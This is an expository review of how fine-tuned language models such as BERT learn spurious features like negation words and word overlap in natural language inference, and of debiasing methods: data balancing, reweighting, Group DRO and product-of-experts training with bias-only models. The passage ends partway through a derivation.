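# Debiasing fine-tuned language models: what happens to spurious features in their representations

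## Spurious features in fine-tuned language models

A language model trained to classify text often learns spurious features, which are properties of the input that correlate with a label in the training data but do not by themselves determine it. The word "not" is a standard example. In several widely used datasets, it appears with one label far more often than with the others, so a model can do well by predicting that label whenever "not" appears. Debiasing methods train a model so that its predictions depend less on spurious features. However, even if a model stops using a spurious feature in its predictions, its internal representations can still encode whether the feature was present.

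### Fine-tuning and the two parts of a classifier

Most of the research uses encoders, which turn text into vectors, such as BERT, released by Google in 2018. During pretraining, an encoder learns to predict hidden words in a very large body of unlabelled text. To fine-tune it, a developer adds a small classification layer and trains the whole network, including the pretrained weights, on labelled examples of the task.

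Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, write the resulting model as two functions, one applied after the other:

f(x) = F(R(x))

R maps the input x to its representation, a single vector (768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT). F is the classification layer, which maps that vector to one score per label. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies the vector by a weight matrix and adds a constant to each score. Standard training chooses the weights of both parts to minimise the average loss, (1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where the loss ℓ is small when the model gives high probability to the correct label yᵢ. The average loss does not depend on why a prediction is right. A feature that points to the correct label nine times out of ten lowers the loss substantially, so training will tend to put weight on it.

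### Natural language inference and its two spurious features

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails, contradicts or is neutral to another, the hypothesis. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SNLI, a Stanford dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs built on image captions. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

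| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are at least three people on a loading dock. | entailment | One woman and two men make three. |
| A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | neutral | Her motive is unknown. |
| A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | contradiction | She is selling them. |

Crowd workers wrote these hypotheses. Each saw a premise and had to write one sentence per label, and the quickest way to contradict a sentence is often to negate it. MultiNLI, a later dataset of about 430,000 pairs from several genres, was collected the same way.

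A simple measure of the resulting feature-label correlation is p(l|w) = count(w, l) / count(w), the share of a word's occurrences that fall under label l. With three labels of about equal size, a word unrelated to the label should score near one third. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found that "Nobody" scored 1.00 for contradiction in SNLI, on 52 occurrences, and "no" scored 0.84. The workers' instructions may have strengthened such correlations. Gururangan and colleagues note that the SNLI guidelines' sample entailment for a premise about two dogs in a field mentions "animals outdoors", and both words became markers of entailment in the finished data.

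The other spurious feature that recurs in this literature is high word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which correlates with entailment, probably because deleting words from a premise usually leaves something the premise entails. In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses used only words from their premise, against 0.2 percent of neutral and contradictory ones. In MultiNLI, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training examples that fit the rule "full overlap means entailment" and 261 that break it. Even those 261 may do little to discourage the rule, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"). A model could handle these by learning about negation without giving up the overlap rule.

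Both 2018 papers tested how well a model can do with such features by training classifiers on the hypothesis alone. A classifier that never sees the premise cannot do the intended inference. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier was still right on 67 percent of SNLI and about 53 percent of MultiNLI, where always guessing the most common label gives roughly 35 percent. Poliak and colleagues got 69 percent on SNLI and beat the most-common-label baseline on six of the ten datasets they tried. These figures don't reflect word overlap between premise and hypothesis, since a classifier can't detect it without the premise.

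### Test sets that expose reliance

Ordinary test accuracy cannot show whether a model relies on a spurious feature, because the test examples usually come from the same workers as the training examples and contain the same correlations. Researchers have therefore built test sets in which the correlation does not hold.

The SNLI hard set is the easiest of these test sets to build. Gururangan and colleagues kept the test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong and ran three strong NLI models of the time on them. The best model scored 86.5 percent on the full test set, 72.7 percent on the hard examples, and 93.4 percent on the easy ones. The hard set can still contain spurious features. For example, removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed examples, which creates a new correlation in the opposite direction.

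HANS, the test set that McCoy and colleagues built for word overlap, is more controlled. It consists of 30,000 pairs generated from templates, half of them entailed, and in every pair the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. For example, the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" follows from the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" but not from "The actor was paid by the judge." The two premises contain the same words, so a model that only checks for overlap must give the same answer both times and get one wrong.

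BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored about 84 percent on MultiNLI's own test examples. On HANS it labelled nearly every pair as entailment, so it was almost perfect on the entailed half and far below chance (50 percent) on the other half. It scored 0 percent on non-entailed pairs that only swap subject and object. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MultiNLI (76 percent accuracy), but their errors fell about equally on both halves, so they were probably not using the overlap rule. Fine-tuned baselines in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) still labelled 94.7 percent of HANS pairs as entailment.

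A low HANS score, however, can reflect more than reliance on spurious features. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compared HANS with the high-overlap examples in MultiNLI's development data. On non-entailed pairs, BERT scored 12.9 percent on HANS and 82.5 percent on MultiNLI. RoBERTa-large, a bigger and later encoder, scored 56.2 and 93.6 percent. HANS has many constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives with reversed roles, and these must cause some of the failures. Comparing two models on HANS is probably safer than relying on the absolute score.

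FEVER-Symmetric does a similar job for fact verification, where the model reads a claim and a piece of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In the FEVER training data, "did not" goes with the label "refutes" 83 percent of the time, according to Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*. Their remedy was to write, for each claim and its evidence, a second claim and a second piece of evidence stating the opposite fact, and then to cross them:

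| | Evidence: he played 13 seasons for the Lakers | Evidence: he played only for the Giants |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers | refutes | supports |
| Claim: Magic Johnson played for the Lakers | supports | refutes |

In the symmetric pairs, every claim appears once with each label, so no phrase in a claim can predict the label. BERT's accuracy dropped from 86.2 percent on the ordinary supported and refuted pairs to 58.3 percent on the symmetric ones, where chance accuracy is 50 percent.

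Splitting an existing test set into groups can also expose reliance on a spurious feature, without the need to write new examples. Each group contains the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. MultiNLI has three labels, so splitting it by label and by the presence of a negation word gives six groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group. Because the groups differ widely in size, average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on a small group. If a group makes up 2 percent of the test set, a drop in its accuracy from 90 to 40 percent lowers the average by only one percentage point. According to *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), the worst MultiNLI group under standard training tends to be neutral examples with negation words, which a model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction would be expected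 to misclassify.

### Correlation, reliance and encoding

Claims about a spurious feature can concern correlation, reliance or encoding, which are easy to confuse but each need their own kind of evidence. For the word "never", correlation means that the word tends to appear in contradiction examples in the training data, reliance means that a given model's predictions depend on it, and encoding means that the model's representation of a sentence contains information about whether the word is present.

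We can measure a word's correlation with a label by counting examples, without running a model. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that the odds of a contradiction in MultiNLI are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present. They add that this number alone does not show that BERT uses the word.

Measuring a model's reliance on a feature requires changing the input or the test distribution and observing how its predictions change. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model rewrite examples to remove a feature while preserving the relation between the sentences, then measured how far the probability of the associated label dropped. Of ten features correlated with a label in MultiNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, and RoBERTa did not rely on features of contradictions that BERT exploited. In sentiment classification, they found correlated features that the model did not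 exploit. Attributing these effects to single features is somewhat imprecise, because the rewrites by default removed several features at once when an example had more than one. But the two encoders had the same training data, so correlation alone cannot explain why they relied on different features.

Whether a model encodes a feature depends only on the representation R(x). The usual test is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the feature from the frozen representation. A model that relies on a feature must encode it at least in part, because the classification layer F receives only R(x). But a model can encode a feature without relying on it. For example, a representation might consist of two numbers, where z₁ measures how strongly the premise and hypothesis conflict, and z₂ is 1 if the hypothesis contains "never" and 0 if not. If F computes its contradiction score as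 3z₁ + 0z₂, a probe can detect "never" perfectly from z₂, yet changing z₂ doesn't change any prediction.

Something similar happens in real models. Mendelson and Belinkov fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI in the standard way, and it scored 38.9 percent on the non-entailed overlap pairs of HANS. A linear probe detected full word overlap with 88.8 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They then trained with debiased focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that a weak model already gets right. HANS accuracy rose to 75.3 percent and probe accuracy to 93.6 percent, so the model relied less on overlap but, if anything, encoded it more strongly. The size of the HANS gain is approximate because the standard model's score had a standard deviation of 18.8 points over five runs, and a model at 75 percent presumably still uses the overlap rule to some extent.

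BERT's failure on subject-object swaps seems to show the same gap between what a model encodes and what it uses, but with a useful feature instead of a spurious one. Other work had shown that BERT can tell subjects from objects, and McCoy and colleagues thought a short fine-tuning run was unlikely to have erased this ability. BERT most likely still had the information but did not apply it to the inference task.

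Not all leftover encoding of spurious features is a defect. Deleting "not" from a sentence usually changes the true label, so even an ideal model has to represent the word. Joshi and colleagues call such features necessary and distinguish them from irrelevant ones, such as stray punctuation.

### Current large language models

Recent experiments suggest that newer models, which are larger than BERT and trained on far more text, still learn such correlations.

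Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, studied a correlation between syntax and subject matter. A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If most questions about geography share one template, a model may learn to respond to the template. In one example, a model answers "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same template but no meaning. For a controlled test, they fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on facts about people, places, organisations and creative works, giving each type of fact its own template. Accuracy was 92 to 94 percent when a fact came in its usual template and 40 to 51 percent when it came in a template from another domain. When they kept the template but replaced key words with their opposites, accuracy was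 still 90 to 93 percent. With random words in the template, it was only 13 to 24 percent, so the "Quickly sit" example is not typical.

The same paper reports drops for GPT-4o, for example from 69 to 36 percent on reworded sentiment prompts, but this evidence is weaker. The authors could not confirm what GPT-4o had trained on. They also counted a template as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it, which would produce some drop in any model sensitive to wording.

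In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models, of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, on two tasks in which they had deliberately introduced a spurious correlation. The first task was to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and the spurious feature was a sentence of opinion added at the end, such as "I think this solution is correct". The second was to distinguish attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, and the spurious feature was the person's gender. In training, one value of the feature appeared in 95 percent of the examples with one label and 5 percent of those with the other; the researchers reversed this at test time. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where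 0.5 is chance. The models averaged 0.06 on mathematics and 0.27 on occupations. A score of 0.06 means that the ranking is almost exactly backwards, as one would expect if the models relied on the opinion and made little use of the solution.

A 95 percent correlation is stronger than most that occur naturally, so the experiment shows how readily these models learn a spurious feature but gives little evidence of how often they do so in use. The same models scored 0.11 on the mathematics task before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning was not the only source of their tendency to defer to a stated opinion. When Matton and colleagues instead fine-tuned on data in which the feature and the label were balanced, the scores on the same reversed test were 0.69 and 0.94.

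## Balancing, subsampling and reweighting the training data

If a spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, one remedy is to change the data so that the feature and label are independent. If y is the label and a is the value of the feature, such as whether a hypothesis contains a negation word, this means that P(y | a) = P(y) for every value of a. Subsampling does this by discarding examples, and group reweighting does it by giving some examples more weight than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead shifts weight during training towards the groups with the highest loss.

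### The six groups of MultiNLI

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a version of MultiNLI that later comparisons of these methods reuse. They counted a hypothesis as negated if it contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". They also set aside half of the labelled examples for validation and testing, so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups, which left 206,175 for training. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give the group sizes:

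| | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral | Share that are contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word | 11,158 | 1,521 | 1,992 | 76% |
| No negation word | 57,498 | 67,376 | 66,630 | 30% |

The correlation is strong where negation occurs but matters little for average accuracy, because only 7 percent of the hypotheses contain one of the four words. A classifier given only whether one of these words is present would do best by answering "contradiction" when it is and "entailment" when it isn't. That would be right on 38.1 percent of the training examples, compared with 33.4 percent for always answering "entailment".

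The definition of the feature is also narrow. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) give the hypothesis "he sat the entire time and didn't move" as an example of a contradiction without negation, since "didn't" is not on the list of negation words. Balancing these groups may therefore leave a correlation between "n't" and contradiction.

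### Subsampling

Subsampling happens once, before training. The developer randomly cuts every group to the size of the smallest, then trains the model as usual on the remaining examples. The smallest MultiNLI group has 1,521 examples, so subsampling the six groups leaves 6 × 1,521 = 9,126. Each label then has a third of the negated examples and a third of the others, so label and negation are independent in the training data.

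Labels are independent of the feature if each label is equally common within each value of the feature, so the six groups need not be the same size. Joshi and colleagues describe balancing this way. It keeps 3 × 1,521 negated examples and 3 × 57,498 others, or 177,057 in all.

| Training set | Examples | Share with a negation word | Contradictions among negated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 206,175 | 7.1% | 76.1% |
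| Six equal groups | 9,126 | 50% | 33.3% |
| Equal labels within each feature value | 177,057 | 2.6% | 33.3% |

Both balanced sets contain 4,563 negated examples, and making either one discards 9,637 negated contradictions, about two thirds of all the negated examples in the data. Making all six groups the same size also discards 98 percent of the examples without negation, and with them most of the evidence about inference in general. Equalising labels within each feature value discards only 10 percent of the examples without negation, but negated examples then make up so little of the training set that a model can handle them badly with almost no increase in its average loss.

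Training on a smaller, balanced set loses less useful information if the model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2024 study which found that fine-tuning pretrained models on a small balanced dataset could make them much more robust than fine-tuning on a large unbalanced one. Matton and colleagues' balanced fine-tuning runs also suggest that balancing still works on current language models, at least when the developer knows the spurious feature.

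### Group reweighting

Reweighting keeps every example but changes how much each one counts. If p_g is the fraction of training examples in group g, and g(i) is the group of example i, the model minimises

(1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) / p_g(i)

An entailed example with a negation word gets a weight of 206,175 / 1,521, or about 136, and an entailed example without one gets a weight of about 3. Every group then has the same total weight, so the label and the feature are independent in the weighted data, as they would be in a set of six equal groups. Idrissi and colleagues got the same effect without changing the loss, by drawing training batches in which each group was equally likely, so the rare examples were repeated often.

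### Group DRO

Equal weights do not guarantee equal accuracy, because some groups are harder to learn than others. Sagawa and colleagues therefore minimise the average loss of the worst group directly:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and n_g for the number of examples in group g. Jumping to the single worst group at every step makes training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a set of group weights q_g that sum to 1 and adjusts them gradually:

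1. Draw an example from some group g and compute its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the group weights so that they sum to 1 again.
3. Update θ with a gradient step on that example, scaled by q_g.

Group DRO gives more weight to a group with persistently high loss until the model improves on it. It doesn't directly aim to make the label independent of the spurious feature, since the weights depend on the losses rather than the group counts. But a model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction will have a high loss on entailment and neutral examples that contain negation, so those groups will gain weight.

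For convex losses, Group DRO amounts to finding a good set of fixed weights, because some fixed weighting has the Group DRO solution among its minimisers. This can fail for non-convex losses, such as those of neural networks. Sagawa and colleagues construct a counterexample with two data points, where the Group DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a solution that does well on one point but has a loss of 1.0 on the other.

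Idrissi and colleagues compared the methods on BERT, tuning each with 50 random settings. Besides MultiNLI they used CivilComments, a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not, where the spurious feature is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. Worst-group accuracies were:

| Training method | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| Group reweighting | 69.6% | 72.0% |
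| Group subsampling | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | 78.0% | 69.9% |

On CivilComments the simple methods did as well as Group DRO. On MultiNLI they barely helped, and in Sagawa and colleagues' comparison, reweighting did slightly worse than standard training (64.8 against 66.4 percent). Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that the negation correlation is too mild for full balancing to be worthwhile, since a model must learn other features anyway to do well on MultiNLI, and balancing removes much of the data it would learn them from. This fits the small gain (from 33.4 to 38.1 percent) that negation alone offers. Still, the subsampled models, trained on 4 percent of the data, had a worst-group accuracy no lower than models given standard training on all of it.

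### Why reweighting fades as training goes on

Reweighting has little effect once a large network classifies every training example correctly and with high confidence, because all the losses are then close to zero and multiplying them by 136 changes very little. The same problem affects Group DRO. When Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI with Group DRO for 20 epochs (passes through the data), it reached 99.0 percent accuracy on the worst group in training but only 66.4 percent on the worst group in testing, about the same as standard training. When they stopped after 3 epochs, worst-group test accuracy was 77.7 percent, against 66.0 percent for standard training stopped at the same point. Average accuracy fell by about one point.

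Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, explain the effect for linear classifiers. Take two labels, coded +1 and −1, and enough parameters to fit every training example. As training without regularisation continues, the direction of the weight vector w approaches the max-margin classifier:

w = argmax over ‖w‖ = 1 of minᵢ yᵢ(w · xᵢ)

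The group weights do not appear in this formula, so reweighted and standard training end in the same place.

That endpoint, the max-margin classifier, can rely on the spurious feature. Up to scale, it is the classifier with the smallest weights that fits every example with a margin of at least 1. Memorising an example by fitting its random noise makes the weights larger, so this classifier tends to memorise as few examples as possible. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorise only the minority examples, where that feature points to the wrong label, while one that uses the intended feature has to memorise a fixed fraction of all the examples if that feature is the noisier of the two. When the minority is small enough, relying on the spurious feature therefore takes less memorising. Reweighting cannot remove this advantage, but subsampling can, because it discards majority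 examples.

The proof covers only linear models with synthetic data, and the accompanying experiments used synthetic data and photographs. In one experiment, networks classified photographs of celebrities as blond or non-blond, with gender as the spurious feature. The large reweighted networks had worst-group errors above 60 percent, compared with 15.1 percent for a large network trained on a balanced subset containing 3.4 percent of the data.

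Idrissi and colleagues found a similar pattern with text. Reweighting and Group DRO peaked early and then declined, while subsampling was more stable. Without early stopping and with only weak regularisation, worst-group accuracy, averaged over two image and two text datasets, fell by 12 points for reweighting, 10.3 for Group DRO and 1.5 for subsampling. Their best reweighted MultiNLI models stopped after 2 epochs. If an epoch is 206,175 draws, training had by then used each negated entailment about 45 times on average but left out about 36 percent of the entailments without negation, so reweighting with early stopping is partly a form of subsampling.

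More recently, *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) used a simplified network to explain why reweighting helps early in training. If common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the network learns to tell the common classes apart about √R times sooner. Suitable weights remove this difference in speed, but the network reaches the same final state with or without them. In a small network trained on handwritten digits with R = 10, standard training separated the common digits by step 40 and the rare ones only by step 183, while reweighting made balanced progress on all of them by step 70. The experiment tested rare labels rather than spurious features, so it applies to language models only by analogy.

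Robust weighting can also start too early. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which applies a variant of Group DRO to supervised fine-tuning, recommends starting it in the second epoch or later, because early losses can be high simply when the representation is still immature. It also treats weight decay, a penalty on large weights, as part of the method. Sagawa and colleagues had found that stronger weight decay did not help BERT on MultiNLI, so probably no single setting suits every model and task.

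### Limits of balancing

All three methods need someone to name the spurious feature in advance and label every training example by whether it has that feature. A few lines of code can do the labeling if the feature is a negation word. But there may be no list of words to search for if the feature is a trait such as political slant, which *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows a model can pick up from financial advice.

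Some methods guess the groups instead. Just Train Twice trains a first model briefly, then gives extra weight to the examples that model got wrong. When Idrissi and colleagues tested it on MultiNLI, its worst-group accuracy was 67.5 percent, no better than standard training. Mislabelled examples also have high losses (*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, 2026), so such a method will emphasise errors in the data along with useful exceptions to the spurious correlation. Even methods that train without group labels usually need them in the validation set to choose between training runs. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 17 points for the three methods that balance or weight groups.

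The number of groups also grows quickly as features are added. Three labels and ten yes-or-no features make 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 groups, or about 67 MultiNLI training examples per group on average, and many groups would be empty. The group labels need not be perfect, though. In a supplementary test on the celebrity photographs, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related feature, wearing lipstick, and added four distracting ones, which made 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9 percent accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7 percent when it used gender itself and 37.8 percent for standard training.

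A further difficulty is that balancing one feature can unbalance another. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows this with a toy grammar for restaurant reviews. Each review has a verb, which may be negated ("was" or "wasn't"), and an adjective, which may be favourable ("delicious") or unfavourable ("disappointing"). A positive review is either a plain verb with a favourable adjective or a negated verb with an unfavourable one, and a negative review is the reverse. Three settings of this grammar give:

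| Positive reviews with negation | Negative reviews with negation | Favourable adjective in positive reviews | Favourable adjective in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, negation predicts the label but the adjective does not. Balancing negation, as in the second row, makes the adjective a strong predictor. The third row, where exactly half of all reviews contain a negation, is the only one in which neither feature alone predicts the label. A realistic grammar has many more such conditions, and natural data will almost never meet them all.

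### The dispute over single-word correlations

Researchers disagree about whether it would be good to meet them all. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues argue in *Competency Problems* (2021) that in language understanding, every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious. The word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it can also appear under negation or in sarcasm. They call a task a competency problem if, for each feature xᵢ, P(y | xᵢ) is the same for every label y.

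They also argue that ordinary data collection will keep violating this condition. Suppose people draw examples from an unbiased two-label pool, but whenever a certain word appears with one of the labels, they reject the example with probability r and draw again. The word then appears with the other label in a share 1/(2 − r) of cases, which is 67 percent for r = 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way leaves this share unchanged and makes it easier to detect. Their test for a word that occurs n times computes

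z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p̂ is the share of those occurrences that fall under the label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, one third in SNLI. After a correction for testing 28,000 words, z must exceed about 5. A word seen 100 times passes at a share of 57 percent, and a word seen 10,000 times already passes at 36 percent. Many ordinary words pass, including "for" and "to" for neutral. In a fine-tuned model, SNLI words with high z raised the probability of their label by 8 to 15 points more than words with low z. But each word was the entire input in that test, so it gives only weak evidence about full sentences.

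Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that balancing single words can leave spurious correlations in place, while balancing every combination of words leaves a model nothing to learn. Their example is a training set of four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set is balanced by Gardner and colleagues' standard. A model can still memorise the four pairs, and it will then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs too would mean adding each one with the opposite label, which would make the labels impossible to predict from the text. They also argue that some correlations are worth learning as defaults. For example, a reader with no further context should assume that someone who receives a gift is happy. They accept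 that balancing helps against some spurious correlations.

This disagreement is partly about aims. Gardner and colleagues want to test whether a model understands how words combine, and they grant that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) supports this point by proving a trade-off in which learning a spurious correlation can lower the test loss when the test data resemble the training data.

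Eisenstein responds by distinguishing two properties. A feature is uninformative if it doesn't predict the label on its own. A label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing the feature would never change the true label. If 80 percent of pizza reviews and 20 percent of sushi reviews are positive, the dish is informative, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't change the sentiment. Negation in the half-and-half grammar is uninformative, but removing it reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein proposes concentrating on features like the dish, which predict the label without affecting it.

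This seems the most useful of the three positions, since it gives a reason to treat "pizza" differently from "not". But word counts can't show which features affect the label, so someone has to know the task. Balancing negation also needs a separate justification under this position. Joshi and colleagues argue that a model should depend on "not" but should not ignore the words that "not" combines with. They add that balancing an irrelevant feature restores the independence that would exist without biased data collection, so accuracy should be about the same with or without the feature. They do not expect this for a necessary feature such as negation, and in their experiments balancing did not equalise accuracy.

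### What balanced data leave open

Subsampling, reweighting and Group DRO all compute their loss from the labels and the model's output, f(x) = F(R(x)). The loss has no term for whether a classifier could read the spurious feature from the representation R(x). Making the feature independent of the label removes the benefit of predicting the label from the feature alone, but if the representation still contains the feature, the classification layer F can ignore it without increasing the loss. The model even needs some features, such as negation, to predict the label, although the last representation could in principle contain only the resulting label. Izmailov and colleagues found that reweighting and Group DRO raise worst-group accuracy mostly by changing how the classification layer weights the features, with little improvement in how well the representation encodes the useful ones.

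## Product of experts and other down-weighting methods

Down-weighting methods use the predictions of a bias-only model in place of the group labels that balancing needs. The bias-only model is a weak model that predicts the task's label entirely or mostly from spurious features. If it gets an example right with high confidence, the example probably fits the spurious correlation, so the main model learns less from that example. After training, the developer uses the main model without the bias-only model.

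### Bias-only models

A good bias-only model does well on the training data by relying on spurious features. The most direct way to build one is to restrict its input to hand-built features. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) did this for word overlap in NLI, using a linear classifier with five inputs: whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words occur in the premise, what share of them do, and the average and maximum distance between the word vectors of the two sentences.

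A second way to build a bias-only model is to hide part of the input. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, fine-tuned BERT on hypotheses alone and got 61.8 percent accuracy on SNLI and 52.5 percent on MultiNLI. They also tried a classifier that represents each sentence only as an unordered sum of word vectors, which reached 81.2 percent on SNLI. They point out that some of that accuracy comes from real evidence about meaning, so a bias-only model can capture more than spurious features.

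Both options require someone to know the spurious feature in advance. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, avoided this by relying on a small network's limited capacity. They fine-tuned TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters to BERT's 110 million, on all of MultiNLI, where it reached 67 percent accuracy. Then they read 1,000 training examples that it got wrong with high confidence. The errors reflected both of the well-known spurious features, though nobody had specified either one. TinyBERT had labelled 46 percent of the examples as contradictions, nearly all with a negation word in the hypothesis, and 51 percent as entailments, mostly with hypotheses that shared five or more words with the premise.

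Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, built a bias-only model by limiting its training data instead of its network. In a preliminary test, they added a number code to 30 percent of the MultiNLI examples, and the code usually matched the label. Early in training, BERT scored 100 percent on test examples with a matching code and almost 0 percent on those with a misleading one. Early checkpoints thus relied on the bias, but their predictions were barely more confident than guessing. Training a copy of BERT for three epochs on 2,000 examples gave more confident predictions.

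Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, built their bias-only model from yes-or-no classifiers, one per label. They found that a model trained on a yes-or-no question, such as "contradiction or not?", picks up spurious features faster than one trained to choose among three labels.

Most of these studies train the bias-only model first and then freeze it. In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) train it jointly with the main model. The two models may share an encoder, so the bias-only model's own loss does not update the encoder's weights. If it did, it would train the shared representation to carry the spurious features.

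### The product of experts

A product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the result to sum to 1. If p_b is the bias-only model's distribution over labels and p_m the main model's, the combined distribution is

p_c = softmax(log p_b + log p_m)

Training minimises −log p_c(y), where y is the correct label. With a frozen bias-only model, only the main model changes.

Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule. Split the input x into its spurious features x_b and everything else, x_s, and assume that the two are independent given the label. For negation, this means that once you know a pair is a contradiction, the presence of "not" gives no further information about the rest of the pair. Then

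p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x_s) p(x_b | y) ∝ p(y | x_s) p(y | x_b) / p(y)

The developer wants a model of p(y | x_s) but usually can't train one directly, because deleting the spurious features from a sentence damages it. The developer can instead fit the whole product to the data. If p_b already supplies p(y | x_b), the main model has to supply the remaining factors. Clark and colleagues drop the factor p(y), which makes no difference in MultiNLI because its three labels are about equally common.

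For a single example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the main model's score for the correct label is p_c(y) − 1. If there are three labels and the main model still gives each a probability of 1/3, the product equals p_b.

- In standard training there is no p_b, so the gradient is 1/3 − 1, or 0.67 in size.
- If the bias-only model gives the correct label 0.9, the gradient is 0.9 − 1, or 0.1 in size.
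- If it gives the correct label 0.05, the gradient is 0.05 − 1, or 0.95 in size.

An exception to the spurious correlation therefore starts with nearly ten times the effect of an example that fits it, and a difference remains as the main model improves. For example, the main model might now give the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, while the bias-only model gives 0.9 to one of the wrong labels and 0.05 to each of the others. The combined probability of the correct label is only 0.49, so the gradient is still 0.51 in size, compared with 0.1 in standard training. To shrink it further, the main model has to become confident enough to outweigh the bias-only model's mistake.

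### What the main model should learn

The following is a derivation, not a reported experiment, and it assumes unlimited data and a main model that can represent any function. For a fixed input x, the expected loss is

−Σ_y p(y | x) log p_c(y | x)

This is smallest when p_c(y | x) = p(y | x). Because p_c is proportional to p_b times p_m, the best main model satisfies

p_m(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) / p_b(y | x_b)

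If the independence assumption holds and p_b is accurate, substituting the earlier formula for p(y | x) cancels p(y | x_b) and leaves p_m ∝ p(y | x_s) / p(y), which does not contain x_b. For example, suppose there are two equally common labels, contradiction and entailment, and a piece of evidence in x_s is nine times as likely under contradiction as under entailment. Suppose also that the bias-only model correctly gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 when a negation word is present and 0.4 when it is absent.

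| | p_b (contradiction) | p (contradiction given x) | Best p_m (contradiction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word | 0.8 | 0.973 | 0.9 |
| No negation word | 0.4 | 0.857 | 0.9 |

The best prediction is the same in both rows, so the main model doesn't need to represent whether a negation word is present. As with balanced data, the loss doesn't penalise it for doing so either.

If independence fails, the general formula is p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x_b) p(x_s | y, x_b), and dividing by an accurate p_b leaves

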